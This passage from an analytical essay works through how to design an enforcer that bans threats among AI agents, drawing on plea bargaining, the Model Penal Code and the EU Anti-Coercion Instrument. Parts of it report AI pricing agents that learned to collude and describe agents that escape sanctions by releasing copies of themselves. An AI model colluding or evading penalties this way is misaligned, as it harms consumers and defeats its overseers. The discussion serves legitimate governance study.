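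Suppose A has extorted 10 units from B, and the enforcer offers to drop the 30-unit fine if A pays the enforcer 20. As with any bribe, A and the enforcer both prefer this deal to the fine, but B gets nothing.

The deal also weakens the ban. If B always pays and the enforcer catches A with probability *p*, a threat is worth 10 − 20*p* to A when A can buy its way out. The deal therefore deters A only if A expects to be caught more than half the time, compared with a third of the time under the full fine. If the chance is 40%, the fine deters A because A would lose an average of 2 units per threat. Under the deal, A gains an average of 2 units per threat and the enforcer gains 8, so they are in effect sharing the 10 units that A took from B.

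Innocent agents would be in danger too. If A is falsely accused of making a threat, it will pay 20 units if it thinks its chance of losing the case is more than two in three. If the enforcer lowers its price to 5, A will pay if it thinks the chance is more than one in six. An enforcer that sets its own prices can therefore make money from weak accusations as well as strong ones.

This deal is extortion because A pays the enforcer not to use a power that the enforcer was given to protect B. The amount isn't the reason, since A would have lost just as much if the designers had set the fine at 20 units from the beginning and required A to pay it into a fund for victims. That payment would have been a known penalty for what A did to B.

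Demanding political support would be even worse. Suppose the enforcer offers to waive the fine if A publicly backs a plan to expand the enforcer's powers. A's opinion of that plan has no bearing on whether A should lose 30 units, so the demand fails the nexus test. A might also lose very little by supporting the plan. If it loses only 1 unit, each threat gains A 10 − *p* on average, which is positive even if the enforcer catches A every time. Agents willing to support the enforcer could then threaten others as much as they liked, while its critics would still have to obey the ban.

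This offer would also be hard to detect. An auditor could find a payment of 20 units, but if A gives a speech instead, the auditor sees only that the enforcer dropped a case and that A, like many other agents, supported the plan. Even an honest enforcer that dropped the case for lack of evidence would look suspicious. An enforcer with no discretion to drop a proven case, like the one described earlier, would avoid both problems.

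### Threatening a heavier charge

Plea bargaining is the hardest case, because most of the warning signs are present and American courts allow it anyway. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), which White discusses, a Kentucky prosecutor charged Paul Hayes with using a forged cheque for $88.30, an offence punishable by two to ten years in prison. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years if Hayes pleaded guilty. If he insisted on a trial, the prosecutor threatened to charge him as a habitual criminal, because he had two earlier convictions, and that charge carried a mandatory life sentence. Hayes went to trial, lost, and was sentenced to life in prison.

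The Supreme Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four. Justice Potter Stewart accepted that a state may not punish someone for using a legal right, and the Court had already stopped prosecutors from bringing heavier charges in revenge against people who appealed. But he thought bargaining was different, as long as the defendant was free to accept or reject the offer. The prosecutor had enough evidence to bring the heavier charge from the start, and he had been open about what he would do. Stewart feared banning such offers would only lead prosecutors to make them in secret.

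This view has some merit. Hayes had an option he would not have had if the prosecutor had charged him as a habitual criminal and refused to negotiate. Prosecutors could also easily get around a ban by filing the life charge first and then offering to drop it. The demand for a guilty plea was at least related to the crime, unlike the demand for improvements to wetlands several miles away.

On the other hand, the prosecutor evidently thought five years was enough for the forgery, as Justice Lewis Powell pointed out in dissent. The prosecutor asked for life only because Hayes wanted a trial. By Elhauge's test this was a contrived threat, because he would not have brought the charge if he couldn't use it to get a plea. Justice Harry Blackmun, who also dissented, admitted that prosecutors could respond to a ban on such threats by starting with the heaviest charge. He thought this would still be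 an improvement, because the public could see what prosecutors were charging people with and judge whether it was fair.

Levine and colleagues object that the Supreme Court protects landowners and state governments from coercive conditions but doesn't apply the same doctrine to people accused of crimes, who are usually much easier to coerce. The water district had to show that its demand was roughly proportional to the effects of Koontz's building, but the prosecutor didn't have to show that the difference between five years and life was proportional to the cost of a trial over $88.30.

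They don't want to abolish plea bargaining. They think a prosecutor may ask a defendant to give up a trial, because that is part of pleading guilty. They would demand a stronger justification for asking the defendant to give up an appeal as well, because this also protects the mistakes of judges and lawyers from review. In one study they cite, defendants gave up their right to review in nearly two thirds of the cases settled by plea agreement. Slobogin and Weisburd (2024) note that some plea offers also require defendants to give up their right to receive evidence the prosecution holds that might clear them.

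The gap between the penalty for confessing and the penalty for losing matters most to innocent agents. Suppose the enforcer offers to reduce A's fine from 30 units to 10 if A confesses. An innocent A will confess if it thinks its chance of losing the case is more than one in three. Now suppose the enforcer also threatens to charge A with an old, unrelated breach, which would bring the total to 300 units. If A expects to win or lose on both charges together, it will confess if it thinks its chance of losing is more than one in 30. Other agents can then learn almost nothing from a confession about whether A is guilty.

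The best practical argument for plea bargaining is that courts couldn't cope without it, because trials are slow and expensive. An AI enforcer might be able to hold a careful hearing with very few resources, which would greatly weaken the argument. If a hearing uses 3 units of resources, avoiding it easily justifies a discount of 3 for confessing, but doesn't explain a discount of 20. With a discount of 3, an innocent A would confess only if it thought it had more than a 90% chance of losing.

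The enforcer could have a good reason to reduce A's fine if A knows where another agent has hidden a device like its own. If that device has a 20% chance of destroying 40 units of somebody's property, finding it in time prevents an expected loss of 8 units. The enforcer could reasonably take up to 8 units off the fine in exchange for the location, because the information helps prevent the kind of harm the fine exists to prevent. But A could also claim the discount by accusing an innocent agent, so the enforcer should reduce the fine only after it has found the device.

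## Designing the enforcer and wording the ban

Even if the fine is a contrived threat, the enforcer's designers can write a rule that allows the fine and forbids A's demand. They have three main options.

**The ban could define threats so that sanctions don't count**, by forbidding only announcements of harm that the speaker has no right to inflict. A has no right to destroy B's goods, so its demand is a threat. If the enforcer has a right to fine A, announcing the fine isn't a threat. This version is the easiest to defend to powerful states because the same wording applies to everyone. But it doesn't cover Alice's threat to mistreat her animals if the law lets her mistreat them. It also lets the enforcer demand something from A in exchange for dropping a fine, because the enforcer has a right to impose that fine.

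One option is to forbid all threats and exempt the enforcer. This version is short, and a machine could apply it without working out who has a right to what. It covers Alice, but it also covers a bystander who tells A that she will call the enforcer unless A leaves B alone. The exemption also has no limits, so the enforcer could demand A's research without breaking the ban.

The ban could apply to the enforcer too, except when it makes threats from a specified list. The designers would have to guess which threats the enforcer will need to make, and someone would have to be able to stop it if it made any other threat. If a new kind of weapon appeared, the enforcer might have to wait for an amendment before it could warn the weapon's owner.

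### The defence for demanding that a wrong stop

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted for states to copy, comes closest to the third option. Section 212.5 makes it a crime to threaten someone in order to unlawfully restrict their freedom of action. It covers threats to commit a crime, to accuse someone of a crime, to expose a damaging secret, and to take or withhold official action.

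People who threaten an accusation, an exposure or an official act have a defence if they believed that the accusation or secret was true, or that the official act was justified, and wanted only to make the other person behave in a way "reasonably related to the circumstances" behind the threat, for example by stopping some misbehaviour or making good a wrong. So a shop owner may threaten to report a cashier to the police to make her return the $200 she stole, but not to make her work unpaid on Sundays. There is no defence for threatening a crime, so he may not threaten to break her windows, however much she took.

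Officials need the same defence as everyone else. A fire inspector may tell a restaurant to clear its exit or close, but the defence doesn't cover him if he asks for free dinners. An enforcer under this rule could tell A to withdraw its demand or pay a fine, but could not ask for A's research.

A designer would have to change the defence, because it depends on what the speaker believed. That is reasonable for a shop owner who can't hold a trial before he confronts a cashier, but too generous to an enforcer, which would have a defence every time it sincerely mistook a harmless message for a threat. The New York Senate's *Coercion; defense* (2014) sets out a stricter version for threats to bring criminal charges. It requires that the speaker's belief be reasonable and that his sole purpose be to get the other person to take reasonable action to make good the wrong. An enforcer could face an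 even stricter rule, under which a court must confirm the breach before any penalty takes effect.

The list of threatened acts is also too narrow. It covers only crimes, accusations, exposure and official acts, so if Alice may lawfully mistreat her animals, it doesn't cover her threat to do so. A ban that copied the list would miss one of the main threats it was meant to stop.

### The European Union's answer to economic coercion

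The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), usually called the Anti-Coercion Instrument, applies when a foreign government restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to make the EU or a member state change its policy. For example, a country might stop buying one member's beef until that member drops its support for a neighbour.

The EU can respond with trade restrictions of its own, so it is open to the same charge as the enforcer. Before its measures apply, it normally notifies the foreign government that they will take effect "unless the economic coercion ceases", which has the same form as A's demand.

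Under the EU's regulation on economic coercion, a government coerces only if it interferes with another's "legitimate sovereign choices". According to the preamble, international law forbids putting serious pressure on a government to do something it isn't obliged to do. Since a government is obliged to stop unlawful coercion, pressing it to stop doesn't count as coercion. The regulation also covers only coercion by "third countries", which excludes the EU and its members. The EU could therefore make any trade threat without committing economic coercion under its own law, though international law would still apply.

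Other states don't have to accept this. In November 2026 China threatened to retaliate if the EU adopted another trade weapon, according to Euronews's *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026). China could write a law like the EU's and call its own restrictions countermeasures. An enforcer stronger than everyone else wouldn't face retaliation, but its exemption would be no fairer.

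The procedure is a better model than the exemption. The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally has up to four months to examine a case. The Council, where the members' governments vote, normally has eight to ten weeks to decide whether there is coercion. The Commission can then take about six months to assess whether a response is justified, and it normally delays its measures by up to three months so that the other government can back down. If every stage took the maximum time, the response would come about 15 months after the examination began. The Commission can act without notice if giving notice would make the measures ineffective.

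Officials must also consider whether the foreign government has a legitimate concern, such as human rights, and whether it tried in good faith to settle the matter first. If that government suspends its coercion and both sides agree to binding adjudication, the EU must suspend its measures until the case is over.

Two of the regulation's limits would make it a poor deterrent in the example. First, the EU's measures may not exceed the injury it has suffered. If B has paid, B's injury is 10 units, so a fine of 30 would be too high. Second, the measures normally end once the other government has stopped the coercion and repaired any damage it was asked to repair, so A would have nothing to lose by attempting coercion, just as if it only had to pay compensation.

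The second limit concerns threats that nobody has carried out. The EU can adopt measures in response to a threat, but they apply only from the date the other government acts on it. If the enforcer fined A only for using its device, and B paid 80% of the time, each demand would earn A an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (5 + 30) = 1 unit, even if the enforcer caught A every time. B might refuse more often, since A would now lose 35 units instead of 5 by using the device, but an extorter whose threats always worked would never pay a fine.

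### A penalty that nobody has used

The EU had still not used the instrument by 19 November 2026, when the Armenian news site mitk.am published *EU Commission Considers Changing Regulation to Strike Back Faster at China*. In January the European Parliament had asked the Commission to use it because President Trump was threatening to annex Greenland, a Danish territory. *European Union Considers New Trade Instrument against China*, on the Macedonian site denar.mk, cites a Politico report that the Commission held back while it tried to negotiate, and that Trump then softened his threats.

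The instrument may still be useful, since a penalty can deter even if no one imposes it, and Trump may have taken the possibility into account. But other governments may also have concluded that the EU would never agree to act. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) argues that the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion, and that the obstacle is political.

*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a policy paper by Schaupp for the trade policy think tank GTPO, gives one reason. The Council can find coercion only if at least 15 of the 27 members, with 65% of the EU's population, vote for it. GTPO collected 27 publicly documented cases of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest case involved seven members, and 12 members don't appear in the data. Some of the cases are probably older than the instrument, but the pattern matters for any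 enforcer that needs votes, because the agents under threat will usually be a minority and the others may not want to annoy the extorter.

France and Germany have proposed a tool that the Commission could use unless a qualified majority of members voted to block it. As of November, the Commission planned to present a formal proposal on 9 December. GTPO suggests a different change. Published indicators would require the Commission to open an examination, and the Commission, not the Council, would decide whether there was coercion. Governments would have more say as the EU came closer to imposing real costs.

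As an automatic first step, an enforcer could be required to open a case whenever one agent demands something from another and mentions a harm, even if the agent making the demand is an ally. Leaving the later steps to political choice would be riskier, because an enforcer that can choose whether to impose a fine can sell its decision. To keep judgement in the process without this risk, a court could decide whether an agent made a threat but have no power to bargain over the consequences.

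### Blocking, fining and where the money goes

Disabling A's device protects B without a threat, but the enforcer has to find the device first, and many dangerous things have ordinary uses. Suppose 100 agents own devices like A's. Each gets 3 units a year from using its device to clear rocks, and one of them will use its device to make a demand this year. If the enforcer can't tell which one, it could disable them all. The owners would then lose 300 units and the enforcer 200, while the one target would be saved an average of 16. If the demand has a 20% chance of ending with someone using the device, disabling them all makes sense only if that device could destroy at least about 2,500 units.

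That is why blocking is a better policy for engineered viruses than for rock-clearing machines. The Model Penal Code draws a similar line. With some exceptions, it bans weapons such as bombs and machine guns that can cause serious injury and have no common lawful purpose. Possessing most other instruments of crime is an offence only if the possessor's purpose is to use them criminally. An enforcer could likewise ban a few devices outright and block the others only when someone aimed them at another agent's goods.

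Fines leave agents freer, because A can keep its device and decide how to use it. But the enforcer has to threaten A, and B may lose its goods before A pays anything. Limits on the size of fines also make them weaker deterrents. Above certain fixed amounts, the Model Penal Code generally limits a fine to twice what the offender gained. Under that rule, A would be fined at most 20 units for extorting 10, which would deter A only if it expected to be caught more than half the time.

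The designers also have to decide what happens to the money. The best compromise is probably to give B back its 10 units and destroy the other 20, so that neither B nor the enforcer profits from the offence. The EU regulation's preamble similarly suggests that the EU may pass on any compensation it obtains to the businesses that suffered the loss.

### Punishing before the offence

An enforcer that was very good at prediction might want to fine A before A made any demand. Philosophers call this *prepunishment*. Many have assumed that it would deter people about as well as ordinary punishment, and so is objectionable only because it seems unjust. Greene argues in *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment* that threatening prepunishment doesn't deter in the ordinary sense at all.

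Greene imagines a company, MegaTech, that lets its employees collect their own pay from a vault every Friday. On Monday, very reliable predictors identify everyone who would take too much, and the company fires those employees. An employee who still has his job on Friday knows that the danger of being fired has passed. If that danger was his only reason to be honest, he would steal, but the predictors foresee this and the company fires him on Monday.

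The policy therefore gets rid of determined thieves and also of everyone who would have stayed honest only under an ordinary threat of punishment. Greene calls this second group *grudgingly compliant*. A society that relied only on prepunishment would imprison many people whom an ordinary criminal law would have deterred. An enforcer that relied only on prepunishment would fine A among the first, because A leaves B alone only when it expects a fine afterwards.

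Combining punishment in advance with punishment afterwards helps only if the later punishment is reliable enough. Suppose a company catches 80% of would-be thieves in advance and 10% of the rest afterwards. It then punishes 82% of the people who would steal at a 10% risk of being caught afterwards. If it instead catches 10% in advance and 80% of the rest afterwards, it still punishes 82% of would-be thieves, but probably far fewer people would steal at an 80% risk. An enforcer that gets better at predicting threats therefore still can't neglect the ones it fails to predict.

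Greene also proposes that a prediction should count only after the person has taken a substantial step towards the crime. A man who would kill his ex-wife if he had a gun can then stay out of prison by not buying one. Similarly, if the enforcer acted on predictions only after A had aimed its device at B, A could avoid the fine by never aiming it.

A footnote in the paper connects this to the debate about threat-refusing agents. Prepunishment would deter agents that follow some decision theories, including the one Yudkowsky and Soares defend, for the same reason that those agents would pay the driver who rescued them from the desert. The same agents might ignore an ordinary fine, but they might also regard the whole policy of prepunishment as a threat and ignore that too.

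Blocking doesn't have this problem. MegaTech could just pay its staff by bank transfer.

### Agents that fines don't reach

Some AI agents would be hard to deter even if they disliked losing units. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) designs rules for AI agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge. Many agents keep no memory between interactions, he notes, so an agent may not know it has been punished. He concludes that sanctions must work by limiting what the agent can do, because the system can't rely on the agent to learn from them. For an agent like this, a fine works only if it leaves the agent too little money for another threat.

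Johnson tested his rules in a simulation with 100 agents. Under moderate attack, 82.6% of the contributions the system accepted were good, compared with 79.1% under simple majority voting. Under heavier attack, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. The simulation never used the sanctions, so these results aren't evidence about punishment, but they do support a procedure the enforcer's judges could use. The most valuable part of the system was requiring reviewers to commit to their votes before seeing anyone else's, which improved precision by more than eight percentage points.

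*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests ways to punish AI agents that secretly cooperate, for instance to keep prices high. These include penalties in the signal from which an agent learns, limits on its tools or communications, and exclusion from the market. The paper also describes a 2024 experiment by Chica and colleagues on simulated pricing agents that had learned to collude. The researchers added to the learning rule a penalty for prices above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, and almost disappeared when it was large.

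This suggests that penalties can work very well on agents that are still learning, as long as the punisher can change how they learn. The enforcer usually couldn't do that to A. If it could, it would be shaping A's motives, which is a much greater intrusion than taking 30 units. A penalty during training also differs from an announced fine because it can change the agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't understand any announcement.

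An extorter could also use copies to evade sanctions. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer could respond to a sanction on "Model A" by changing 1% of its parameters and releasing it as "Model A.1". Similarly, if A creates a copy that owns nothing and the copy threatens B, the enforcer has nobody to fine unless it can trace the copy to A. If it can't, the demand is worth 10 units whenever B pays, even if the enforcer catches the copy every time.

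*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing from maritime law. When a ship causes damage and its owner is hard to find, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's working capital or "arrest" its software. The agent would need a lasting identity, such as one recorded in a register, so that others could find it.

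A register would help the enforcer only if registered agents had something to lose. The enforcer could require every owner of a dangerous device to deposit 30 units, which would restore the fine's effect on copies. But with 100 owners, this would tie up 3,000 units to guard against one likely extorter. The enforcer would also punish agents for refusing to register, which Huemer would reject. The fairest version of the requirement would probably apply only to devices so dangerous that the enforcer might otherwise ban them.

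Even a registered agent may be hard to judge. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Idowu and colleagues note that heavy penalties could make agents avoid useful cooperation. A heavy fine for threats could similarly discourage honest warnings. If a supplier's AI agent predicts that the enforcer will mistake "we'll have to stop deliveries if you don't pay" for a threat, it may stop the deliveries without warning.

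### Threats that carry themselves out

A machine that carries out threats automatically may go ahead where a person could have changed their mind at the last moment or noticed that something had gone wrong. Suppose 1,000 agents each pay a monthly demand under threat from an automated device, and one payment in 10,000 fails to register. About once every ten months, a device will go off by mistake and destroy 40 units belonging to someone who paid on time.

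One mistake can also cause others. If B has a machine that automatically destroys 30 of A's units whenever A harms B, a payment error will set off A's device and then B's machine before either owner knows about the error. If A has another device that responds to attacks, the exchange continues, though neither owner has decided to fight.

Automation can also make containment dangerous. A could build its device to go off if anyone tampers with it. If the enforcer tried to disable it and failed, B would lose 40 units, when it could have paid A 10. The attempt itself costs 2 units, so it would be better than letting B pay only if the enforcer had more than an 80% chance of success. The enforcer might still try at lower odds to discourage other extorters, but then it would be acting partly for deterrence. A ban that applied only once A made its demand would often come too late, so it should also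 cover building such a device in order to threaten someone.

The enforcer's own penalties also need safeguards against false alarms. It can freeze A's 30 units automatically, because it can return them if it has made a mistake, but it should not destroy them until the court has reviewed the case. If the enforcer has only minutes to stop a device, it may have to act without a court, but it should choose the measure that is easiest to reverse.

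### A clause and five cases

A ban that follows the third option and borrows the Model Penal Code's defence could be quite short.

1. No agent, including the enforcer, may make a demand by announcing that serious harm will follow a refusal, or build a device for that purpose.
2. An agent other than the enforcer may still announce (a) that it will withhold its own work, trade or vote, (b) something that it has a right to do and would do even if that influenced nobody, or (c) something that it has a right to do, if it demands only that the hearer stop, avoid or repair a related wrong.
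3. The enforcer may announce only that it will (a) block a breach of its published rules or (b) impose the published penalty once the court has confirmed a breach. It may not change or drop a penalty in return for anything.
4. The court decides who has a right to what. The enforcer may not amend these rules.

Rule 2(a) exists because rule 1 would otherwise ban most strikes. Workers who threaten to strike for higher pay usually wouldn't stop work if doing so influenced nobody, and their employer may not have wronged them. The exception also allows a country to threaten a trade embargo and the only maker of a medicine to demand whatever it likes. Other laws would have to deal with those cases. The enforcer can't use the exception, so it may not threaten to withdraw its protection.

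The table compares the clause with simple versions of the other two options.

| Announcement | Ban on threats of harm the speaker has no right to inflict | Ban on all threats, with the enforcer exempt | The clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demands 10 units from B or it will destroy 40 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden by rule 1 |
| The enforcer announces a 30-unit fine for threats | Allowed if it has a right to fine | Allowed | Allowed by rule 3(b) |
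| The enforcer announces that it will disable A's device | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed by rule 3(a) |
| The enforcer offers to drop the fine for 20 units | Allowed if it has a right to fine | Allowed | Forbidden by rule 3 |
| Another agent tells A to withdraw its demand or it will report A | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed by rule 2(c) |

The first result holds even if A claims that B owes it the 10 units. Rule 2(c) would let A demand them back only by announcing something A has a right to do, such as suing B.

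Rule 1 would forbid the fine if rule 3 didn't permit it, so the clause treats the fine as a threat that the enforcer may make. This is more honest than calling it a warning, and it limits how the enforcer can use the permission. The limits also exclude some useful deals. For example, the enforcer couldn't reduce A's fine in return for A disclosing the location of another agent's device, unless the designers added a published discount for that.

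Disabling the device is the easiest case. But rule 3(a) covers only breaches, so the enforcer should, where possible, let A keep using the device to clear rocks.

The private agent, D, causes the most trouble. If D tells A to withdraw its demand, D is helping to enforce the ban without using the enforcer's resources. If D instead asks for 5 units to keep quiet, rule 2(c) doesn't protect it, because paying D repairs nothing. But D could claim that it would have reported A anyway, in which case rule 2(b) allows it to sell its silence. The designers would need to add a rule that nobody may accept payment for hiding a breach.

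B, having already paid, could also threaten to report A unless A returns the 10 units. Rule 2(c) allows this, as section 212.5 probably would, and B gets its units back quickly. But if every victim settled this way, extorters would only ever pay compensation, which wouldn't deter them. If the enforcer destroyed the whole 30-unit fine, B would have a good reason to settle, because reporting A would get B nothing. If the enforcer gives B 10 of those units, B can report A and still get its units back.
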